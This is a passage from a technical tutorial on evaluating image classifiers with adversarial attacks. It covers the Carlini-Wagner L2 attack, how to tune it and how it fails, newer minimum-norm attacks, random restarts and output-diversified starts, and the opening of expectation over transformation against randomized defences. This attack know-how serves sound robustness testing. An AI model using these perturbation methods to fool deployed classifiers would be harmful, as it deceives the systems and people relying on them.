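$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

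Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is a confidence setting that is normally zero. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is a hinge function that equals the largest other logit minus the target logit while the target logit is smaller, and zero otherwise. Once $f$ is zero, only the distance term has a nonzero gradient, so the optimiser moves the image back towards the original.

The untargeted form uses the true class $y$:

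$$f(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

which is the margin with a floor at $-\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner consider this version faster but often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. On CIFAR-10 that means nine runs for each image.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a single number $d$ describes the change, and that the margin is $3 - 2d$. The untargeted objective is

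$$J(d) = d^2 + c \cdot \max(3 - 2d,\ 0).$$

Below $d = 1.5$ the slope of $J$ is $2d - 2c$, so $J$ falls until $d$ reaches $c$. With $c = 1$ the minimum is at $d = 1$, where $J = 2$, compared with 2.25 at $d = 1.5$. The margin is still 1, so the attack fails even though the optimiser has found the exact minimum. With $c = 2$ the slope is negative all the way to $d = 1.5$. Beyond it the hinge is zero and the slope is positive, so the attack stops at $d = 1.5$, the true smallest change. Every $c$ from 1.5 upwards gives the same result.

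The two logits tie at exactly $d = 1.5$. In practice, the optimiser steps back and forth across the boundary, and the attack keeps the misclassified image closest to the original.

With a large $c$, the attack may settle at a needlessly large change, because its first steps go wherever the hinge falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. The example doesn't show this problem because it lacks the thousands of directions in which an image can move. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, though with larger changes. Taking the smallest $c$ that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

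### Why the hinge uses logits

When logits are far apart, probabilities saturate and their gradient vanishes, as it did in the cross-entropy attack on Pang and colleagues' 2020 defence. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying every logit by 100 turns the margin into $300 - 200d$. The label still changes at $d = 1.5$, so the network is no more robust. But in 32-bit arithmetic, a loss computed from probabilities has a gradient of zero at $d = 0$, while the logit hinge has a gradient of -200.

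Defensive distillation had almost exactly this effect. It trains a network with the logits divided by a constant, typically 100, and drops the division at test time. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 482 on average with distillation and 5.8 without. With the easiest target class, distillation raised the mean L2 change that their attack needed from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit marginal, which slightly understates the result on CIFAR-10, where the distance roughly doubled. However, 0.36 is still below 0.5, a common L2 budget for that dataset.

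Saturation is also a problem on ordinary networks. Between an image and its adversarial version, the target class's logit rises almost linearly, so one value of $c$ works along the whole path. The probability follows an S-shaped curve. Carlini and Wagner measured its average slope as about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the descent is hundreds of thousands of times too large at the end. In their comparison on MNIST, the logit hinge reached the target class every time. The same hinge on probabilities succeeded 80% of the time with the easiest target, 44% with a random one and 18% with the hardest.

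### Keeping the pixels valid

Every value in the image must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can confuse an optimiser with momentum, because the next step starts from an image that the optimiser did not choose. The attack instead works on an unrestricted variable $w$ for each value:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1).$$

Since tanh lies between -1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid image. The slope of $x'$ with respect to $w$ is $2x'(1-x')$, which is one half for mid-grey and almost zero near black or white. Very dark and very light pixels therefore change slowly at first. A fully black pixel would need $w = -\infty$. The paper's accompanying program, Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), avoids this by shrinking the image's range very slightly, which puts black at about $w = -7.6$. Brightening that pixel to 0.1 means raising $w$ to -1.1, which takes hundreds of steps at a learning rate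 of 0.01.

The change of variables matters less than the loss. On MNIST, using the logit hinge and the easiest target, the mean distance was 1.94 with the tanh change of variables and 1.95 with clipping after every step.

### The algorithm in order

The program optimises with Adam, a form of gradient descent that uses momentum and rescales the step for each variable.

1. Convert the image to $w$. Set $c$ to 0.001 and its permitted range to between 0 and $10^{10}$.
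2. Start from the original image with Adam's memory cleared.
3. Take up to 10,000 steps on the squared distance plus $c$ times the hinge.
4. After every step, check the label. If the attack has succeeded with a smaller change than any before, save the image.
5. Adjust $c$. After a success, make it the upper limit and try the midpoint of the range. After a failure, make it the lower limit. Then try ten times as much if nothing has succeeded yet, or the midpoint if something has.
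6. Go back to step 2 until nine values of $c$ have had a run, then return the closest image saved.

In the one-dimensional example, the nine values are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and 1.5625. The first four fail and the other five succeed. The last is just above the threshold of 1.5. Carlini and Wagner also recommend repeating the descent from random starting points, which this program does not do.

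The returned image's pixel values still need rounding to whole numbers from 0 to 255, which can undo the attack. An L2 change of 0.17 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 0.003 per value, less than one step of 1/255. When rounding restored the right label, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again, and this repair never failed.

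| Setting | Default in the program | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Values of $c$ | 9 | Each one is a complete run. With only five, the example would stop at $c = 10$. |
| Steps per run | 10,000 | Time grows in proportion, up to 90,000 steps for one image and target. |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | A smaller rate finds closer examples but needs more steps. |
| First $c$ | 0.001 | A low start uses up runs on failures, a high one on coming down. |
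| $\kappa$ | 0 | A higher value gives larger changes. |
| Early stopping | off | Turning it on saves time but can end a slow run too soon. |

Attacking all nine wrong classes of a CIFAR-10 image with these settings takes up to 810,000 steps. Many of those steps are a precaution, because Adam came within 5% of the best result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. An evaluator can reasonably use 1,000 steps for a first pass and the full setting only on images where the first pass fails.

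### Raising kappa

With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops at the boundary, where a little noise can restore the right label. A positive $\kappa$ keeps the hinge active until the wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's by $\kappa$. In the example the attack stops at $d = (3+\kappa)/2$, so $\kappa = 1$ gives $d = 2$ and a margin of -1. If noise shifts the margin by up to 0.8 in either direction, this image stays misclassified, while an image at $d = 1.5$ would regain its label about half the time. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 makes the change to the image a third larger and raises the smallest $c$ that works from 1.5 to 2.

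Carlini and Wagner tested $\kappa$ with a second network rather than noise. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made examples against one and showed them to the other. The share that fooled the second network rose steadily until $\kappa$ reached 20, then stayed close to 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate took $\kappa = 40$. Because $\kappa$ is measured in logits, these values do not carry over from one network to another. If every logit is 100 times larger, $\kappa = 20$ gives only as much protection as 0.2 did before. A positive $\kappa$ also helps against a random defence, because the margin leaves room for the logits to change, but it does not correct a noisy gradient.

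### How a run fails

A failed run returns a larger change than necessary or no adversarial example, and either result can be mistaken for robustness. It helps to record the final margin, the distance and the outcome for every value of $c$.

If $c$ is too small, the margin settles at a positive value, as it does at $d = 1$ in the example, and a larger $c$ moves the image further. If every $c$ succeeds and the distance is still shrinking at the last one, the search began too high or ended too soon. A good search includes both failures and successes. The right range for $c$ depends on the scale of the logits. With a margin of $0.03 - 0.02d$, for example, the threshold would be 150. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, fixes $c$ at 1 by default and leaves out the search to save time, so its version would fail on such a network.

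With too few steps, the margin is still falling when the run ends. A larger $c$ doesn't help, because the length of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. In the example, 100 steps of 0.01 bring $d$ to about 1 whether $c$ is 10 or 10,000. Published attacks can have this problem. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes a Carlini-Wagner attack with ten steps of size 0.01, made stronger by searching over more values of $c$. The wider search would not make up for the short run, because ten such steps in the tanh variables move a mid-grey value by about 0.05 and a nearly black one hardly at all.

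A learning rate that is too small produces the same symptoms, since the image never reaches the boundary. Raising the rate or the number of steps tenfold shows whether either was the limit. If the rate is too high, the image jumps back and forth across the boundary, and the closest successful image may lie well beyond it. In that case, lowering the rate reduces the distance.

The remaining failures come from judging success on the wrong output. The instructions for Carlini's *nn_robust_attacks* (2016) specify a model that returns its scores without the softmax. If the model returns probabilities instead, the hinge barely changes when the network is confident. If $\kappa$ is 1 or more, the attack cannot succeed, because the program requires the target to lead by $\kappa$ and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

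Two details of the code can also inflate the measured success rate. The attack is targeted by default, so if an evaluator passes in the true labels, it searches for images that the classifier gets right and succeeds almost every time, at a distance of about zero. When the attack finds nothing, the program returns a uniform mid-grey image. Most classifiers will mislabel that image, so a script that checks only the label will count the failure as a success.

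The model must also include the whole defence. The evaluator can catch most of these mistakes by rounding the saved images, classifying them with the defence's own prediction function and measuring the distances again.

### Later attacks that look for the smallest change

The search over $c$ takes the most computation in the attack, and later methods avoid it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such method, DDN, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed too many iterations to be practical during training. DDN uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length of the change by a separate rule. If the current image fools the classifier, the next change is slightly shorter, and otherwise it is slightly longer. Foolbox, another attack library, uses 100 steps, starts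 with a length of 1 and changes the length by 5% at each step. In the one-dimensional example, this rule first crosses the boundary after nine steps, at 1.551, and reaches 1.502 after 35.

FMN (fast minimum-norm) works with other norms as well as L2. After a success, it shrinks the permitted radius towards the smallest change found so far, and after a failure it expands the radius. FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, treats the class boundary near the current image as flat and moves to it while staying close to the original image.

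Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They gave each one 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. For each image they took the smallest change that any attack had found as the best available estimate of the true minimum. They then scored each attack by

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*},$$

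where $\rho$ is clean accuracy and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attacks break every image. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to $\epsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the same area for the combined attacks. If all images start out correct, each area is simply a mean distance, with anything above $\epsilon_0$ counted as $\epsilon_0$. Suppose the best known distances for three images are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and an attack finds 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The means are 0.4 and 0.433, so the attack scores (0.6 - 0.433)/(0.6 - 0.4), or about 83%.

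DDN ranked first for L2 on ImageNet and tied for first with APGD on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. Jérôme Rony co-wrote both DDN and the benchmark. The Carlini-Wagner attack did not make the top five, and its score depended heavily on the implementation. The averages below are over five CIFAR-10 networks. The other columns are for one of the five, a network with strong adversarial training, and the last column gives the share of images misclassified with no limit on the size of the change.

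| Attack and library | Average optimality | Optimality, trained network | Misclassified, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 92.9% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Adversarial Library | 81.8% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 78.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 78.3% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 69.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Torchattacks | 64.8% | 84.4% | 72.9% |

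An evaluator using the ART version would have wrongly concluded that 39% of images withstand changes of any size. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so it used about three backward passes for every forward pass and ran out of budget after fewer steps.

The ranking measures efficiency. Nine Carlini-Wagner runs of 10,000 steps need about 180,000 passes, 90 times what the benchmark allowed, so the scores do not show how well the attack performs when run for that long. It is also unsafe to rely on any single attack. On a network with obfuscated gradients, FAB scored between 1% and 2%, even though it eventually found a misclassification for more than 93% of images. On the same network, the best Carlini-Wagner version scored 79.0%, DDN 83.2% and APGD 95.8%.

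Researchers still report the Carlini-Wagner attack, usually as an addition to a standard suite. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, uses it alongside AutoAttack. Specialists in measuring smallest changes now largely use other attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, left it out of their pool of seven attacks. Their procedure for choosing the best L2 combination selected ALMA, PDGD and a smallest-change version of APGD over DDN and FMN. With 4,000 passes per image, this combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 defences that were not used to choose it.

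For an ordinary differentiable classifier, one of the newer attacks is the better first choice. The Carlini-Wagner attack is more useful when a defence has an unusual failure condition, because the attacker can replace $f$ with that condition and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

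## Repeat the attack from random starting points

The Carlini-Wagner program starts its runs for all nine values of $c$ at the original image. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current image, which doesn't show whether another direction would eventually lead to a better result. If the first steps go the wrong way, the run can head towards a poor local optimum, and extra steps only bring it closer.

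Adding a third class to the one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the true class's logit leads class A's by $2 - 1.5d$ and class B's by $3 + 3.5d$. The margin is the smaller of the two leads. At $d = 0$ class A is closer, so the attack increases $d$ until the margin reaches zero at $d = 1.33$, and returns that distance. In the other direction, the label changes to class B at $d = -0.86$, so the attack has overstated the smallest change needed by more than half.

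PGD with a budget of 1 fails from the same start. It moves to $d = 1$, where the margin is still 0.5, and never reaches $d = -1$, where the margin is -0.5. The two leads are equal at $d = -0.2$, and PGD moves toward $d = -1$ from any start to the left of that point. A start drawn uniformly between -1 and 1 falls there 40% of the time.

### Restarting the Carlini-Wagner attack

In their paper, Carlini and Wagner propose picking several random starting points in a ball around the original image and running a fixed number of steps from each. The ball's radius is the distance from the original image to the closest adversarial example found so far. Their program doesn't include these restarts, so some later papers, including *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), describe the original attack as having none.

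A point drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball is nearly always close to the surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of the radius, so these starts are about as far from the original as the best example already found. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start closer to the original. Their FAB attack makes its first run from the original image and later runs from random points at half the best distance, or half a preset threshold if that is smaller. Neither rule is clearly better for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and an evaluator can reasonably alternate between them.

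A restarted attack then works as follows.

1. Run the ordinary attack from the original image, including the search over $c$, and record the distance $r$ of the closest success.
2. Draw a random number for each colour value from a normal distribution and scale the whole list to an L2 length of $r/2$ or $r$. If nothing has succeeded yet, use the largest budget of interest in place of $r$.
3. Add the list to the original image, clip the result to just inside the valid range, and convert it to the tanh variables.
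4. Clear Adam's memory and run the attack again, with the same starting point for every $c$.
5. If the new run finds a closer adversarial example, save it and update $r$.
6. Repeat from step 2, then report the smallest distance for each image.

When the attack starts from a noisy copy of an image, the distance term must still measure the change from the original. If an evaluator gives the noisy copy to the unmodified program, the program measures distances from that copy, and these distances can be too small or too large.

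Each restart takes as much computation as the first run if it repeats the whole search over $c$. Later searches can be shorter because the value that worked before is usually a good guess. They should still cover a range, since another route may need a different $c$. In the example, the attack reaches class A only with $c$ above about 1.8, while 0.5 is enough for class B.

Restarts are simpler for PGD, which already begins at a random point inside the budget. For L-infinity, it starts by changing each colour value by an independent, uniformly random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Once an attempt succeeds on an image, later restarts at that budget can skip it. A Carlini-Wagner restart is still worthwhile after a success because it may find a smaller change. However, PGD needs a new set of restarts for each budget.

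### Score each image by its worst result

The rule for combining AutoAttack's four attacks also applies to restarts: an image is broken if any restart breaks it. The attacker needs only one adversarial example and can check each candidate on their own copy of the classifier before using it. (With a random defence, every extra candidate is also another chance of a lucky draw, so successes there need checking on fresh draws.)

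Suppose an evaluator runs three restarts on four images.

| Image | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 | Any restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | broken | broken | | broken |
| B | | broken | | broken |
| C | | | broken | broken |
| D | | | | |
| Success rate | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The average success rate over restarts is 33% and the best single restart reaches 50%, but the attacker has adversarial examples for three of the four images. The average is the chance that one randomly chosen run succeeds, so adding restarts doesn't raise it. The best single restart's rate leaves out images that only other restarts broke.

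*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, defines both rates explicitly. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ succeeds on image $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ initially correct images and $K$ attempts on each, the two rates are

$$\text{per image} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{per attempt} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}.$$

Papers often use "attack success rate" both for the average over several runs and for the share of images on which at least one run succeeds. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares networks that use differential attention, a new form, with networks that use standard attention. Its main results are averages over several PGD runs. An appendix repeats the attack with three random starts for each image, and success rates rise on all four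 datasets. The networks with differential attention remain more vulnerable, so the averages were good enough for comparing the networks, but they underestimated how vulnerable each one is.

The same rule applies to distances. If three Carlini-Wagner restarts return 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 for an image, its score is 0.5.

### The chance of success after k restarts

Let $p$ be the probability that one restart breaks a particular image. A restart fails with probability $1 - p$, and $k$ independent restarts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

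$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the three-class example $p$ is 0.4, so two restarts succeed 64% of the time and five succeed 92% of the time. For a 95% chance of success, an image with $p = 0.5$ needs five restarts and an image with $p = 0.02$ needs 149. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, $p$ is the chance of finding an example within a given budget, and the formula is only approximate because the starting radius depends on earlier runs.

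The formula holds for one image at a time. If 40 of 100 images have $p = 0.5$, 40 have $p = 0.02$ and 20 have $p = 0$, the average $p$ is 0.208. The table gives the expected number of broken images, and its last row gives the number calculated from the average $p$.

| | 1 restart | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 images with $p = 0.5$ | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 40 images with $p = 0.02$ | 0.8 | 7.3 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
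| 20 images with $p = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 100 images** | **20.8** | **47.3** | **74.7** | **80.0** |
| Prediction from the pooled average | 20.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Pooling goes wrong because the easy images are broken early and the hard ones remain. The pooled formula gives an image that has survived ten restarts a 20.8% chance of being broken by the next, but for nearly all survivors the chance is 2% or zero. Pooling never underestimates the attack's success, because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so its value at the average $p$ is never below its average over the images. The pooled figure would suggest that ten restarts had found nearly all the breakable images, when about 33 remained.

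The other ways of scoring also understate the attack's success here. After 100 restarts, the success rate averaged over restarts is still about 20.8%, and the best single restart breaks about 29 images, compared with 74.7 for all the restarts combined.

To estimate $p$, an evaluator can run a fixed number of restarts on a small sample of images, without stopping at the first success, and record the share of restarts that succeed on each image. If all $k$ restarts fail on an image, $p$ is below about $3/k$ with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the attack and settings tested, and a different loss or step size might succeed immediately on the 20 images with $p = 0$.

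### Logit pairing and 10,000 restarts

Most experiments with thousands of restarts date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks that are small by today's standards. The best-known case concerns logit pairing, a training method that penalises a network for giving different logits to paired images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced the method. Adversarial logit pairing pairs each image with its adversarial version, and Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two variants use no adversarial examples and need less computation. Clean logit pairing pairs ordinary images with each other, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

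Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own versions of the low-compute variants because no official ones were available. They tested these models on 1,000 random MNIST images with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, or 76.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The default attack took 40 steps of size 2.55 from one random start. The researchers then searched for better settings, arrived at 200 steps of size 50, and repeated that attack from 10,000 starts. They counted an image as broken if any start broke it.

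| Training method | Default PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 1 start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The variants that take less compute to train had almost no robustness. For clean logit pairing, better attack settings removed 33 points of apparent accuracy and restarts removed another 25. Restarts also reversed the order of the last two rows. Adding logit pairing to adversarial training seems to help slightly when the attack uses one start, but to hurt when it uses 10,000.

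Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. They marked a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, above which the true class has a probability below 10%, so with ten classes some other class must score higher. For some images, only a small fraction of starts exceeded this loss. These are the low-$p$ images of the model above, and plots of the loss around such images show many local maxima.

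On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, logit squeezing's accuracy fell from 27.0% under the default attack to 7.0% with tuned settings and 1.7% with 100 restarts. The team also tested an adversarial logit pairing network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy under targeted attack fell from 31.8% to 10.0% and then 3.6%. A follow-up, *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), used five restarts of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD and found that logit-constraining methods were still too weak on their own but could help when combined with adversarial training.

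### Where restarts help, and where they repeat a mistake

Random restarts usually lower a robust network's accuracy by a few points. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on small ImageNet images before adapting it to CIFAR-10. At 8/255, its accuracy was 57.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% under 100. Marius Mosbach then tested it independently with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. The two results are not strictly comparable, since Mosbach used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Still, going from 20 to 100 steps had lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the remaining weakness lay in where the runs started.

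Repeating an attack helps much less when the attack is unsuitable. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared L2 attacks on the first 500 test images of three datasets. They ran 40-step PGD from one starting point and from 10,000, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for up to 100,000 steps for each value of $c$. Their own attack uses the fact that common networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. It finds the closest adversarial example in one region by solving a convex problem, then samples a new region near the best result so far.

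The table gives accuracy under attack for two networks, one trained against L-infinity attacks and one against L2 attacks.

| Network and L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity training, 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training, 1.25 | 33.6% | 30.2% | 11.4% | 12.4% |

On MNIST, 10,000 restarts of PGD exposed a good deal of hidden weakness but still overestimated accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a single-start Carlini-Wagner attack did far better than 10,000 runs of PGD. Every PGD run used the same loss, 40 steps and a step size of a quarter of the budget, so restarting could not correct any flaw in those choices. The restarts were also slow. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took about 18 hours per budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack 55 hours for all budgets and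 the linear-region attack 150 hours.

Accuracy that stays level as restarts increase can be misleading, as in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2020). To defend a network, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues trained it to respond very little to random noise. They then restarted a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack up to 400 times from random perturbations of a fixed L2 length, and measured accuracy at ten L2 budgets from 0.01 to 20. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped slightly over the first few restarts and then stayed level, which they took as evidence of robustness. Other results in the paper point to gradient masking. At a budget of 10, PGD run directly on the defended network left 67% accuracy, while PGD images made on an undefended network cut it to 22%, so there were adversarial examples that the restarts had missed.

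More recent papers mostly use restarts to check adversarially trained networks. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses old adversarial examples during training, reports only a nominal fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy when its 40-step PGD gets more restarts, and infers that its gradients are sound. A larger fall would have revealed a problem, but the network of Fidel and colleagues shows that a nominal one is weaker evidence that the gradients are sound.

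### Better starting points

Random noise in the pixels often leaves the logits nearly unchanged, so different random restarts can begin from almost the same network output. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Tashiro and colleagues measured an average logit distance of 0.38 between pairs of uniformly random starts. Their alternative, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), raised it to 6.41.

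ODI draws a random weight between -1 and 1 for each class, then takes two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits while staying inside the budget. The attack starts from the resulting image. Every restart draws new weights, so one might begin by raising the logits for cat and ship and lowering the one for frog, and the next might push the logits in different directions.

In the tests below, Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD with 20 restarts. When they added ODI, they ran two fewer PGD steps to offset ODI's two, so both versions took the same number of steps. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with ten restarts and kept the smallest L2 distance for each image. All the networks were adversarially trained.

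| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, random starts | With ODI | Mean Carlini-Wagner distance, random starts | With ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The ImageNet distance fell by a sixth, which is a lot for two extra gradient steps.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, MultiTargeted, which changes the objective at each restart. Each restart picks a wrong class $t$ and raises $z_t - z_y$, but any misclassification counts as a success. In the three-class example, a run that targets class B moves left from every start and always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, one run per wrong class finds the best attack if the set of permitted images is convex,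 as it is for the usual budgets. They also tried ordinary PGD on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. With two restarts, it found 96.2% of the possible misclassifications, but only 92.4% when just one of the wrong classes was reachable. Robust networks tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so ordinary restarts are least efficient on the networks for which evaluation matters most.

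Deep networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not hold for them. On a well-known MNIST network, tuned PGD with ordinary restarts reduced accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it only to 88.36%. The CIFAR-10 results, however, favour better starting points and varied targets.

| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network | Steps × restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PGD, random starts | 1,000 × 180 | 44.51% |
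| PGD with ODI | 20 × 20 | 44.45% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 44.03% |
| Tuned PGD with ODI | 150 × 20 | 44.00% |

With diversified starts, 400 steps per image did about as well as 180,000 from random ones.

Changing the loss within a run can also reduce computation. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity modified APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack. Their hybrid uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and then switches to the scaled logit difference. The stronger version also begins with a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. On one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, with 100 steps and a single start, standard APGD left 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.23% with the scaled loss. The hybrid reached 67.44% in 275 seconds. Targeted APGD reached 67.29%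 but took 1,938 seconds, seven times as long. The hybrid trailed targeted APGD by more on some other datasets, up to 0.7 points on house-number photographs. It therefore suits repeated testing during development better than a final evaluation.

### Dividing the effort and knowing when to stop

Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with one restart, then using any remaining computing time for more restarts. The evidence supports that order. Against logit pairing, tuning was as effective as 10,000 restarts, and on the CIFAR-10 network of Croce and colleagues, no number of restarts made up for using the wrong attack.

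1. On about 100 images and with one start, tune the loss and step size. Then double the number of steps until accuracy, or the mean distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack, stops falling.
2. Run the attack on all images once for each wrong class. With hundreds of classes, use the ten or so with the highest logits.
3. Restart on the images that remain, with ODI if possible, and double the total number of restarts each round. For smallest-change attacks, keep every image whose best distance is still above the smallest budget of interest.
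4. Stop when two doublings in a row break no new images, or when the distances have stopped shrinking to the precision the paper will report.

Doubling the number of restarts matters because progress looks slow when they are added one at a time. In the 100-image model, the eleventh restart breaks no new images about half the time, even though 33 breakable images remain. Each doubling between 1 and 128 restarts breaks at least five more images on average, while the doubling from 256 to 512 breaks 0.2. A small evaluation can still stop too soon if the remaining images all have a very low $p$, so papers should report the number of restarts alongside the accuracy.

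An evaluator comparing attacks should count the total number of gradient computations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that attacks with built-in restarts or parameter searches have an unfair advantage unless the evaluator limits their computing time. Extra restarts may add little, and an attack with more restarts can still be weaker than another with fewer. Across 30 combinations of network and L2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein found that FAB left an average accuracy of 36.4% with 10 restarts and 35.6% with 100, while PGD with 100 restarts left 44.9%.

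## Average the gradient over the defence's randomness

Restarts alone do not defeat a random defence, because each run may fit only the random draws it used. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed random resizing and padding, which resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a 331 by 331 background of zeros. There are 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using fixed patterns, then tested the resulting images on the random defence.

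| Patterns used in the attack | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The random defence labels 97.3% of unmodified images correctly, so the attack on one pattern achieved nothing. In another test, Xie and colleagues limited the defence to four patterns, which differed by one-pixel shifts. The attack used three of them and cut accuracy on those to 0.8%, but the classifier still labelled 70.2% of images correctly under the fourth.

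The cause resembles overfitting in training. A perturbation has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, and the optimiser uses any combination that lowers the margin on the patterns it is run on, including fine detail that works only at one alignment. Running more steps fits the perturbation more closely to those patterns but does not help it work on others.

### The expected loss and its gradient

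Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the whole distribution. Let $T$ be the distribution of the defence's random transformations and $t$ one draw from it. For a fixed budget, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x' \in B} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws, weighted by their probabilities. If there are $N$ equally likely transformations, this is a sum of $N$ losses divided by $N$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attacker can differentiate each loss separately and average the results. In general,

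$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f(t(x')), y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average, so a sample can estimate it. At every step the attacker draws $m$ new transformations $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ and computes

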